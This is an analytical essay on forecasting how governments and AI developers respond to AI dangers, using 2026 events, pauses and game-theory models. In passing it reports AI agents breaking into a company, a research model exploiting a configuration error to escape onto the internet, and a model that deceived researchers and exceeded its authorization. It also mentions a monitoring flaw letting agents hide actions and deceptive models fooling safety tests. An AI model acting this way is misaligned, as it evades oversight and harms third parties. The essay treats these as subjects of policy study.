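| Stop Rogue AI Act, 9 September | No, not passed | Sponsors cited the breach |
| White House accord, 29 September | No, voluntary | Covers unintended hacking by models |
| Senate hearing, 30 September | No | The breach was a main subject |
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | No order yet | Began before OpenAI's disclosure |
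| Chip rental rule, 16 November | Yes | None; it concerns China |

The response was strong when measured by proposals and attention. Legislators from both parties proposed a bill within two days, and the president and six company leaders signed an accord within ten weeks. By mid-September, dozens of AI bills were before Congress, though some aimed to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

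The response was zero if measured by binding rules, because the only binding measure in the table had a different cause. Suppose the breach raised perceived risk in Congress by one point. If the forecaster measures the response by legislative activity, and that rose from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale, then b, the change in response per point of perceived risk, is 4. If the forecaster uses binding rules, and those stayed at 1, b is 0.

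The second score is more relevant to a forecast of catastrophe, since a pending bill doesn't remove any danger. Attention would be a good substitute only if it reliably led to laws, and so far it hasn't. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about one in nine, according to the trade association's figures in Broadband Breakfast, and Congress had passed none of its AI bills from 2023 and 2024. By 18 November, 12 of the 435 House members had sponsored the FRONTIER Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan was rewriting the bill that month to preserve stricter state laws, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

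But "zero" may only mean "not yet". After mid-September the House had one working week left before its election break, and only 136 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and 4 December. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that the breach will eventually lead to a binding federal law. Suppose also that such a law, if it comes, takes 18 months on average, with the same chance of passing in each month. The probability of seeing no law in the first four and a half months is then

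e^(−4.5/18) = 0.78

even if one is certain to come. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a law will eventually come falls only from 50% to 0.78/(0.78 + 1), or 44%. If there is still no law at the end of 2027, it falls to about 28%. The 18 months are a guess, and with an average of three years, the first figure would be 47%. The absence of a law by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none is coming.

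The White House's response is harder to interpret. If Trump meant what he said about takeover, he thought the risk was low, so the weak response is poor evidence of how he would act if he believed the danger was real. But he may have dismissed the danger as a way of opposing regulation that he would have resisted anyway.

### From a near miss to mass casualties

One way to use a near miss is to assume that a worse event would bring at least as strong a response. On that assumption, an AI disaster that killed thousands of people would almost certainly lead to bills within days, hearings within weeks and some form of agreement with the companies. This sets a minimum for attention, but the minimum for binding rules is still zero, so q, the chance that a serious incident leads to a strong response, could be almost anything.

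The events of 2026 also cast doubt on the assumption that more harm brings more regulation. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models after a jailbreak that had caused no visible damage. In July OpenAI's agents did more harm by breaking into a real company, but no comparable order followed.

The kind of danger and the powers available probably explain the difference. In June officials feared that foreigners would misuse a model, and they could respond with export controls. They had no equally obvious tool for dealing with a developer that had lost control of its own agents and reported it. OpenAI had also begun tightening its own safeguards, which made an order look less necessary, and it had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did. Two cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, but they suggest that the number of deaths alone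 won't determine the response to a disaster, and that officials will act faster if they already have a suitable power.

In that respect the breach may have raised q. If a disaster happened in 2027, bills would already be drafted, including one that would let the commerce secretary halt a model's development, and a group of legislators would already have studied the problem. In July 2026 those legislators were still introducing the bills.

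If AI agents killed thousands of people, it would be less certain who was to blame. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse after the July attack, but it couldn't identify the model until OpenAI came forward. A company whose agents had caused the deaths would have far stronger reasons than OpenAI did to stay silent.

Hugging Face's experience also shows how an AI attack can increase demand for AI. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because these resembled a hacker's. The company used an open-weight model instead and advised other defenders to have one ready, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards. After a much larger attack, many organisations might follow the same advice and call for more capable and less restricted models while Congress was trying to limit them.

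## What can a few developers reveal about caution?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have sometimes stopped work for weeks when their own systems misbehaved. But their record can't show how strongly the industry would respond to a larger danger, because there are only about five such companies in the United States, and they react to the same events and to each other.

### A dropped pledge, then several pauses

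In early 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise it had made in 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The pledge also covered deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that general pledge with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It makes no promise to delay if several companies have similarly capable models and some lack strong safety measures.

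Anthropic (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation when it announced the change, along with safeguards that no company could achieve alone. It also admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. So even the company that built the models had trouble deciding how large P should be.

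The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic then put three further versions of the policy into effect by 26 May, so a forecaster can't assume that the current version will still apply when the danger is greater.

In the nine months after the February policy, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models and stopped some training, even though the policy gave reason to expect fewer pauses. The table separates pre-training from reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

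| Developer | What stopped | For how long | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | From April | Fable 5, a later model with stronger safeguards, went on public release in June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July breach | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
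| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in summer | A temporary pause |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed, without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks from November | Still on hold, until January at the earliest |

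None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece and let some restart under tighter controls. Forlini (2026) reports that other research and customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose hacking ability had been one reason for the slowdown.

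OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model had also tried to deceive researchers during tests, according to a newspaper report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

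Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. But ETV Bharat reported that he also mentioned a delay to one of Meta's own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Anthropic weakened its written promise, yet its pauses became more frequent. A forecaster who measured either company's caution by its statements would have misjudged its conduct.

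### Why five companies are fewer than five cases

The events of July to September show why it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI as five separate tests of how developers respond to danger.

In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. A later count put the number of signatures at 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, whose companies were the two that paused most visibly.

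When Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses on 31 August, it referred to the letter and promised to say more about how it would contribute, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

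Four companies are unlikely to have reached the same conclusion separately on the same Saturday. The executives may have held this view for months and waited until they could express it together. In that case, they changed their expectation of what rivals would say on 12 September, not their estimate of the danger.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that within hours on 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact.

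The companies also copy each other's practices more slowly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first policy. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei describing one way this happens. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

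The companies also share outside pressures. All five operate under the same federal government and read about the same breaches. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking public offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own while it worked on safety. If investors had become more concerned about accidents, that could have made both companies more careful at the same time.

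Within a company, much can depend on one person. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them. Amodei wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Mythos Preview had changed his view of the risk. If one model changes one executive's mind and his rivals then endorse his essay, counting companies gives four reactions to what may have been a single reassessment. If each pair of companies' decisions had a correlation of 0.5, five companies would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

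### What a perfect match would prove

If the five companies did decide independently, a researcher who wanted to know what makes a developer cautious might look for a trait that only the companies that paused share. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced pauses in training, and both earn most of their money from selling AI. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, and SpaceXAI belongs to a rocket company. This pattern looks like evidence that dependence on AI revenue makes a developer more careful, perhaps because an accident would threaten its whole business.

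Chance could easily produce such a match. The number of ways to choose two companies from five is

(5 × 4)/2 = 10.

If two of the five companies pause at random, the chance that they are the two with the trait is 1 in 10, because there are ten possible pairs. No other pattern among five companies has a lower chance. If only one company has the trait and only that company pauses, the chance is 1 in 5. Even a perfect match therefore can't pass the usual test for statistical significance, which requires a chance of 5% or less. Reaching 1 in 20 would take at least six companies, three with the trait and three without.

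The researcher can also choose among many traits. With five unrelated traits, each shared by two companies, the chance that at least one matches the pauses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Anthropic and OpenAI share several traits, including their plans for public offerings, and the two pauses support every explanation based on a trait that only these two companies have.

The evidence is even weaker if the companies' decisions depend on each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI always move together, they count as one unit, and the other three companies count as one each. If one of these four units pauses at random, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it is the pair with the trait.

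### How much the caution cost

Precautions that require a significant sacrifice are stronger evidence that a developer is careful than easy ones, because careless developers often take the easy ones too. Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer has a 95% chance of publicly endorsing slower development, and a careless one has an 80% chance. An endorsement then raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 54%. If a careful developer has a 50% chance of pausing development at a significant sacrifice and a careless one has a 10% chance, such a pause raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

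Developers may even profit from endorsing regulation. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. If rules would keep out smaller rivals, careless developers have a reason to ask for them too.

OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and each affected only part of its work. The company says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Its monitoring could be a greater burden than either pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running models) being monitored. Over a year, that equals 73 days of the monitored computing. The pauses and the monitoring affect different work, so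 they aren't strictly comparable, but the monitoring has no planned end.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed customers' upgrade by only two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have appeared, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company with no interest in preventing catastrophe might have shelved it too. If a careless developer had a 30% chance of pausing instead of 10%, the probability that the developer in the example above is careful would rise to only about 63% after the pause.

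Giving up a lead is the kind of caution that hurts a developer most. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at times sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi agrees that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Anthropic's delay to pre-training is the best candidate in 2026 for an example of caution by a developer. Amodei says no safety incident caused it, which makes it unusual among the year's training pauses. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, compliance and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Amodei is willing to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

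Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering on 19 November, so it could afford to wait. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. How much Anthropic loses in the end depends on what rivals do with the six weeks. OpenAI was close behind or ahead, since it claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

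### What each company expects from the others

A developer that won't pause alone might still join a general pause. Let D be the value a company places on the danger that its own pause would remove. Suppose that pausing costs it 1 unit if its rival pauses too, and 6 units if the rival carries on and takes the lead. If the company thinks the rival will pause with probability p, the expected cost of pausing is

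p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p,

and the company pauses when D is greater than this. With p at 0.2, D has to exceed 5. With p at 0.6, it has to exceed 3, and under a reliable agreement, where p is 1, it has to exceed only 1.

Suppose growing danger raises D from 2 to 4. A company that puts p at 0.2 carries on, and a forecaster watching it would conclude that b is zero, even though the company would have paused if it had put p at 0.6. When two rivals both have a D of 3, each will pause if it is sure the other will and carry on if it is sure the other won't, so the same level of danger can lead to a joint pause or a race.

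A company's refusal to pause on its own is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under an agreement. In the example, a company that puts p at 0.2 and carries on shows only that its D is at most 5. It would still join a reliable agreement if its D were between 1 and 5.

Developers describe their position in similar terms. According to the employees' letter, each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Fudan University summarises a report which argues that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, and which proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification. The argument against pausing alone also suits any company that would rather not pause. The pressure doesn't prevent every pause, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But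 those pauses lasted weeks and much of the companies' research continued, so they reveal little about whether either company would stop for long enough to lose a lead.

Nobody has yet observed how these companies behave when p is close to 1. By 4 December they had signed a voluntary accord on internal checks but had not paused jointly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. In his second essay, Amodei suggests that Congress consider a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Such a law would raise p for every company it covered.

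A forecaster would make the opposite mistake by assuming that companies that call for coordination would accept it in practice. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to thezvi, neither has fully kept that promise, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. They would have to give up far more to join a long pause than to admit evaluators.

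### Pauses that nobody announces

Outsiders learn about most of this conduct from the companies themselves, and sometimes late. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October. Someone listing pauses on 22 October would have recorded this one as 32 days long, though it had ended after 11.

Outside checks on OpenAI's safeguards were also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

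Anthropic's release schedule became public in a similar way. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Amodei confirmed part of this in his 30 November essay, writing that Anthropic had recently pushed back its releases.

Unannounced pauses would also undermine the comparison between the five companies. Google or SpaceXAI may have stopped a training run without telling anyone, and either would have had commercial reasons for secrecy. If either did, at least three companies paused, including one without the trait that Anthropic and OpenAI share. Those two might then differ from the others in their readiness to publicise a pause.

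## Would the same pattern hold for far more dangerous systems?

Nobody can tell from the record, because formulas that fit the past four years equally well predict very different responses at higher levels of danger. Suppose perceived risk, x, has ranged from 1 to 3 since 2022, and a far more dangerous generation of AI would raise it to 10. This scale and the response scores in the table are illustrative.

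| Perceived risk (x) | Straight line: 10x | Levelling curve: 60x/(x + 4) | Reversing curve: 13x − 1.1x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| 5 | 50 | 33 | 38 |
| 10 | 100 | 43 | 20 |

Between x = 1 and x = 3, the three formulas differ by at most five points. That difference is too small to detect in a survey with a six-point margin of error, like the one of local officials before and after ChatGPT's release. But at x = 10, the highest prediction is five times the lowest.

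The straight line would hold if politicians kept reacting in proportion to voters' fears, however great those fears became. The levelling curve, which can never exceed 60, describes a society that eventually cannot respond any more strongly, perhaps because everyone open to persuasion has already changed their mind. The reversing curve peaks at about x = 6, after which governments increasingly treat a dangerous system as a powerful one that they must build before a rival does.

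An alarm somewhat worse than any so far would be of limited help in choosing among the three curves. An observation at x = 5 would count against the straight line, but the other two curves are only about four points apart there. They cross near x = 6.7, where both predict a response of about 38, although one is still rising and the other has begun to fall. None of the three allows for a response that stays modest up to some threshold and then jumps, a pattern that would also fit the record.

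### What could strengthen the response

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that regulation would become stricter and broader as AI systems became more capable and people became more afraid of losing control of them. His evidence included the pause letter, the UK summit and Biden's executive order, all of which came while AI was still fairly harmless. He gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

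More dangerous systems would probably provide clearer evidence of the danger. After the Hugging Face hack, sceptics could still blame lax security. That explanation would be harder to defend if agents repeatedly escaped from well-secured laboratories. If the systems harmed more people, more victims could sue, campaign and vote.

Security agencies might become more involved too. They have money and technical staff, and the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 showed that officials can act against a security threat without a new law. But an agency that fears a system in foreign hands may want the same system for itself, so its involvement could speed up development as well as restrain it.

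Public positions can also change suddenly, because people often wait for others to speak first. In a legislature of 100, for example, 10 members might support a pause whatever their colleagues do, 20 might join once there are 15 supporters, and the other 70 once there are 30. If an alarm leads four of those 70 to join early, support stops at 14. If it leads five to join early, support reaches 15, the group of 20 joins, and the total of 35 brings in everyone else. A forecaster who had watched support rise from 10 to 14 would have no reason to expect that one more early supporter would bring it to 100.

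Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, which Barnett quotes, that nothing would set off such a cascade for advanced AI. He thought no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come and that nobody would look foolish for acting. The September 2026 appeal by the heads of rival AI companies is some evidence against him because it made worry respectable among executives, though no joint pause had followed by December.

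Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find a threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that models two states, each choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state switches from racing to pausing once it sees the danger of losing control as great enough. The researchers argue that this perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a poll of the public doesn't measure how officials weigh that danger against falling behind China.

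### What could weaken or delay it

The perceived reward for winning may rise along with the danger. A simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues shows why this matters. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure they use. If the rival pauses, a state that races wins unless catastrophe strikes, while a state that pauses has an even chance of a safe win. The expected values are

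race: 0.85 − 0.15C

pause: 1 − W/2.

Pausing is better when C is greater than (W/2 − 0.15)/0.15. If W is 0.5, this threshold is about 0.7, so a state that puts C at 1 will pause. If a more powerful technology doubles both C and W, C rises to 2 but the threshold rises to 2.3, so the state races. As on the reversing curve, the state becomes less cautious even though the catastrophe is twice as bad.

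If the rival races anyway, the size of the catastrophe may not affect the state's choice. Suppose a second racer adds no further risk, so that the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether the state races or pauses. Then 0.15C cancels out of the two expected values, and racing is better for any W above zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which rivals race and deploy early however large the catastrophe. If a second racer did add risk, C would affect the choice again.

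Different assumptions can produce the opposite result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A forecaster therefore can't choose which curve to use from theory alone, but can use theory to identify what to measure, such as how much each side thinks it would lose by coming second.

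Proof that superintelligence is possible could make states race harder. Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build it makes pausing more attractive, because a state that races may give up safety for nothing. More capable systems would reduce that uncertainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

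*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in a race. In the experiment, players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player ahead faster, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. However, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm everyone. Players in a small game may also be more or less reckless than officials facing a real catastrophe.

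Economic dependence on AI would make some responses more disruptive. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on Anthropic's models, officials would hesitate to repeat the June directive, which led the company to switch off two models for everyone. Dependence would be less of an obstacle to a ban on training more capable models, since customers could keep using the existing ones. Companies and investors that had counted on the next generation would still oppose such a ban.

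People may also get used to alarms. Barnett quotes a story by Marius Hobbhahn in which the public forgets serious AI incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, and would worry more about harm from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year. The strength of the response depends on how fast the incidents get worse. Suppose each alarm has only 70% of the effect of an equally bad one just before it. If all the alarms are equally bad, their combined effect can never exceed about 3.3 times that of the first. If each is twice as bad as the last, and its effect is proportional to its severity, each alarm still has 40% more effect than the one before.

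Even a strong response might come too late. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 transcripts. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass. When it takes effect, the danger will be 2.8 times as great if it has doubled every year, or about 23 times as great if it has doubled every four months.

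Perceived risk may also lag behind actual risk. More capable systems may be better at hiding misbehaviour, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. If the actual danger is 10 but officials perceive only 5, the straight line gives a response of 50 instead of 100, and the levelling curve gives 33 instead of 43. On the reversing curve, underestimating the danger raises the response from 20 to 38, because officials don't yet realise how powerful the system is.

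### Lucas's critique

Choosing the right curve wouldn't be enough if the curve then changed. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time predicted the effects of new policies using equations fitted to past data. Lucas objected that even an equation that described the past perfectly could fail, because it summarised decisions people had made under the old policy, and they would decide differently under a new one.

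He wrote the standard approach as

y(next) = F(y, x, θ, ε),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random disturbance, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave. Economists tried out different policies by changing x while keeping θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that the government follows. A change of rule then has two effects, because it changes what the government does and also how people react.

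One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that invest. Existing estimates treated any credit as permanent. But if companies know a credit will soon end, they hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, after five years without one, could have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicted. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the ratio somewhat.

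He made a similar argument about the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When prices rise unexpectedly, sellers may mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods, and produce more. An economist would see a stable link between inflation and output. If the government then tried to exploit the link with permanently higher inflation, sellers would come to expect it and the extra output would disappear.

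Good short-term forecasts don't solve the problem. Lucas pointed out that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which helped them predict the next few quarters but not the effects of a new policy. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted each year's number of AI bills from the previous year's number would have learned little about the response at x = 10.

In a forecast of society's response to AI, b corresponds to θ. b describes how people react to danger given what they expect governments, companies and one another to do. Those expectations could change if AI became far more dangerous, or if people believed a forecast about the response.

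Suppose the danger is 10, and the effort people make now to reduce it equals half the danger they expect to remain after society responds later. If they expect no later response, their effort is 5. Suppose also that each unit of effort, such as drafting laws or training inspectors, lets the later response remove 12% of the danger. A forecaster who observes an effort of 5 will predict that the later response will remove 60% of the danger.

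If people believe this forecast, they expect a danger of only 4 to remain, so they reduce their effort to 2. The later response then removes only 24%. The forecaster measured every quantity correctly, but the forecast failed because people relied on it. To find a forecast that stays true when people believe it, let s be the share removed. Effort is then 5(1 − s), so

s = 0.12 × 5(1 − s), which gives s = 0.375.

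Economists use the term "rational expectations" for beliefs that match what happens in this way. In the example, confidence in a later response lowers the share that the response removes, from 60% to 37.5%.

Barnett's essay shows how such confidence could affect decisions. Because he expected substantial regulation by default, he urged people in effective altruism, a movement that includes many AI safety advocates, to focus on the quality of regulation instead of on making sure it happened, though he also warned against complacency. But Trump revoked Biden's order, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, about 15 months after it was signed. The revocation doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2035, but an advocate who stopped pressing for regulation in 2023 could have been relying on a rule that would soon be gone.

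Developers may also change what they do because they expect a response. A company that expects a ban on large training runs might hurry to finish one before the ban takes effect, as firms hurry to use a tax credit before it expires.

Lucas thought forecasters had some hope of predicting how people would respond when a government changed policy through rules that everyone had discussed and understood, but little when it made a series of unannounced decisions. By that standard, reactions to a law that required a halt whenever a model failed a particular test would be easier to predict than reactions to another surprise directive like the one in June 2026.

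### When past behaviour is still a guide

Economists have disagreed about how much the critique matters in practice. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, noted that simple models based on past data often appeared stable even though the US Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates. He simulated an economy of people who look ahead, changed the central bank's rule by about as much as it had changed historically, and found that a simple model fitted to the results held up well. He explained that past policy changes had been modest and that plausible versions of the economy were not very sensitive to them.

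Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the usual tests were bad at detecting instability. Those tests assumed that a model's random errors were equally large before and after a change in policy, although the change itself could alter their size. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found that the critique did matter for US data. Economists with decades of regular statistics could still disagree about whether a relationship had changed, so four years of evidence from AI politics are unlikely to settle whether the same pattern would hold for far more dangerous systems.

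Rudebusch's argument still gives forecasters some reason to extrapolate to similar conditions. If perceived risk rises from 3 to 4 while institutions and expectations change little, society will probably respond much as it has recently. A rise to 10 would be a much larger change than the ones he studied.

Some human motives would probably stay the same even then. Lucas expected that people's willingness to shift work and sales between periods would remain fairly stable, because it depends on tastes and technology. The equivalents here are people's wish to stay alive and politicians' wish to win elections. But stable motives don't guarantee a stable response. In the race example, the state compared expected values the same way throughout, yet it switched from pausing to racing when the stakes changed.

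Extrapolating from the past four years therefore requires that people's motives stay stable and that the danger becomes visible in the same way as before. Barnett's optimism depends partly on the second condition, because he expected capabilities to increase continuously and noticeably over years, giving people time to study failures. His optimism would lose that support if capabilities jumped suddenly or systems hid their abilities. The perceived gain from racing, relative to the danger, would also have to stay roughly the same, as would people's expectations of what others will do.

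The same pattern would hold only if institutions also stayed stable, which is doubtful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that other dangerous industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, while comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing. Since 2022 a president has revoked his predecessor's order, Anthropic has rewritten its main safety pledge, and the Commerce Department has reinterpreted its own powers. New institutions might make the response stronger than the record would lead us to expect, but they would also make predictions from that record less reliable.

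### A large response can still fail

Even a correct forecast of the size of society's response would not tell us how much danger remains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith that helps to separate the response from the danger. The capability frontier is the level of AI that a developer has reached, and the safety range is the highest level the developer can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level, so the frontier is more likely to move beyond the safety range.

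Suppose the frontier starts at 6 and rises by 2 a year, while the safety range starts at 8 and rises by 1 a year. Without any response, they meet at 10 after two years, and development is unsafe from then on.

| Response | Size | When it starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt to capability growth | Very large | Year 3 | Unsafe from year 2 to year 4 |
| Capability growth cut from 2 to 1 a year | Moderate | Year 1 | Safe throughout |
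| Safety progress raised from 1 to 2 a year | Moderate | Year 1 | Safe throughout |
| Strict rules that change neither rate | Large | Year 1 | Unsafe from year 2 |

The complete halt is the largest response, but it comes after two years of unsafe development that a much smaller change in year 1 would have prevented. A late response has to do more, as in the model where a limiter has to outpace growing capacity. Harm done during those two years might also be irreversible, in which case the halt would not make up for the delay.

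Barnett accepts that strict rules could fail even if they are extensive and adopted early. He writes that the world might act aggressively on AI safety yet barely change the probability of human extinction, because the action is badly designed. His example of bad design is a copyright law that Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law banned bypassing digital locks, even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography and so made computer systems less secure.

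Safety tests could fail in a similar way if a model can tell when developers are testing it. Barnett reports that when he asked Oliver Habryka which policies Habryka still didn't expect, Habryka named tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool. Suppose a government requires every developer to run a test that such a model can pass by behaving well until its release. An index of regulation would rise, and good results would reassure the public, but the model would be as dangerous as before.

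## Can other hazardous technologies fill the gap?

Other hazards can fill part of the gap, because governments have had to respond to serious nuclear accidents, disasters caused by medicines, and pandemics. But their responses varied widely and depended heavily on conditions other than the size of the harm, so they support only a loose estimate of q, the chance that a serious AI incident would lead to a strong response.

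### Focusing events

Political scientists call a disaster that pushes a problem onto the political agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more narrowly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's definition of a "potential focusing event". Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The harm falls on a definable place or group. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. The Hugging Face breach roughly fits the definition, since an event can qualify by revealing a danger.

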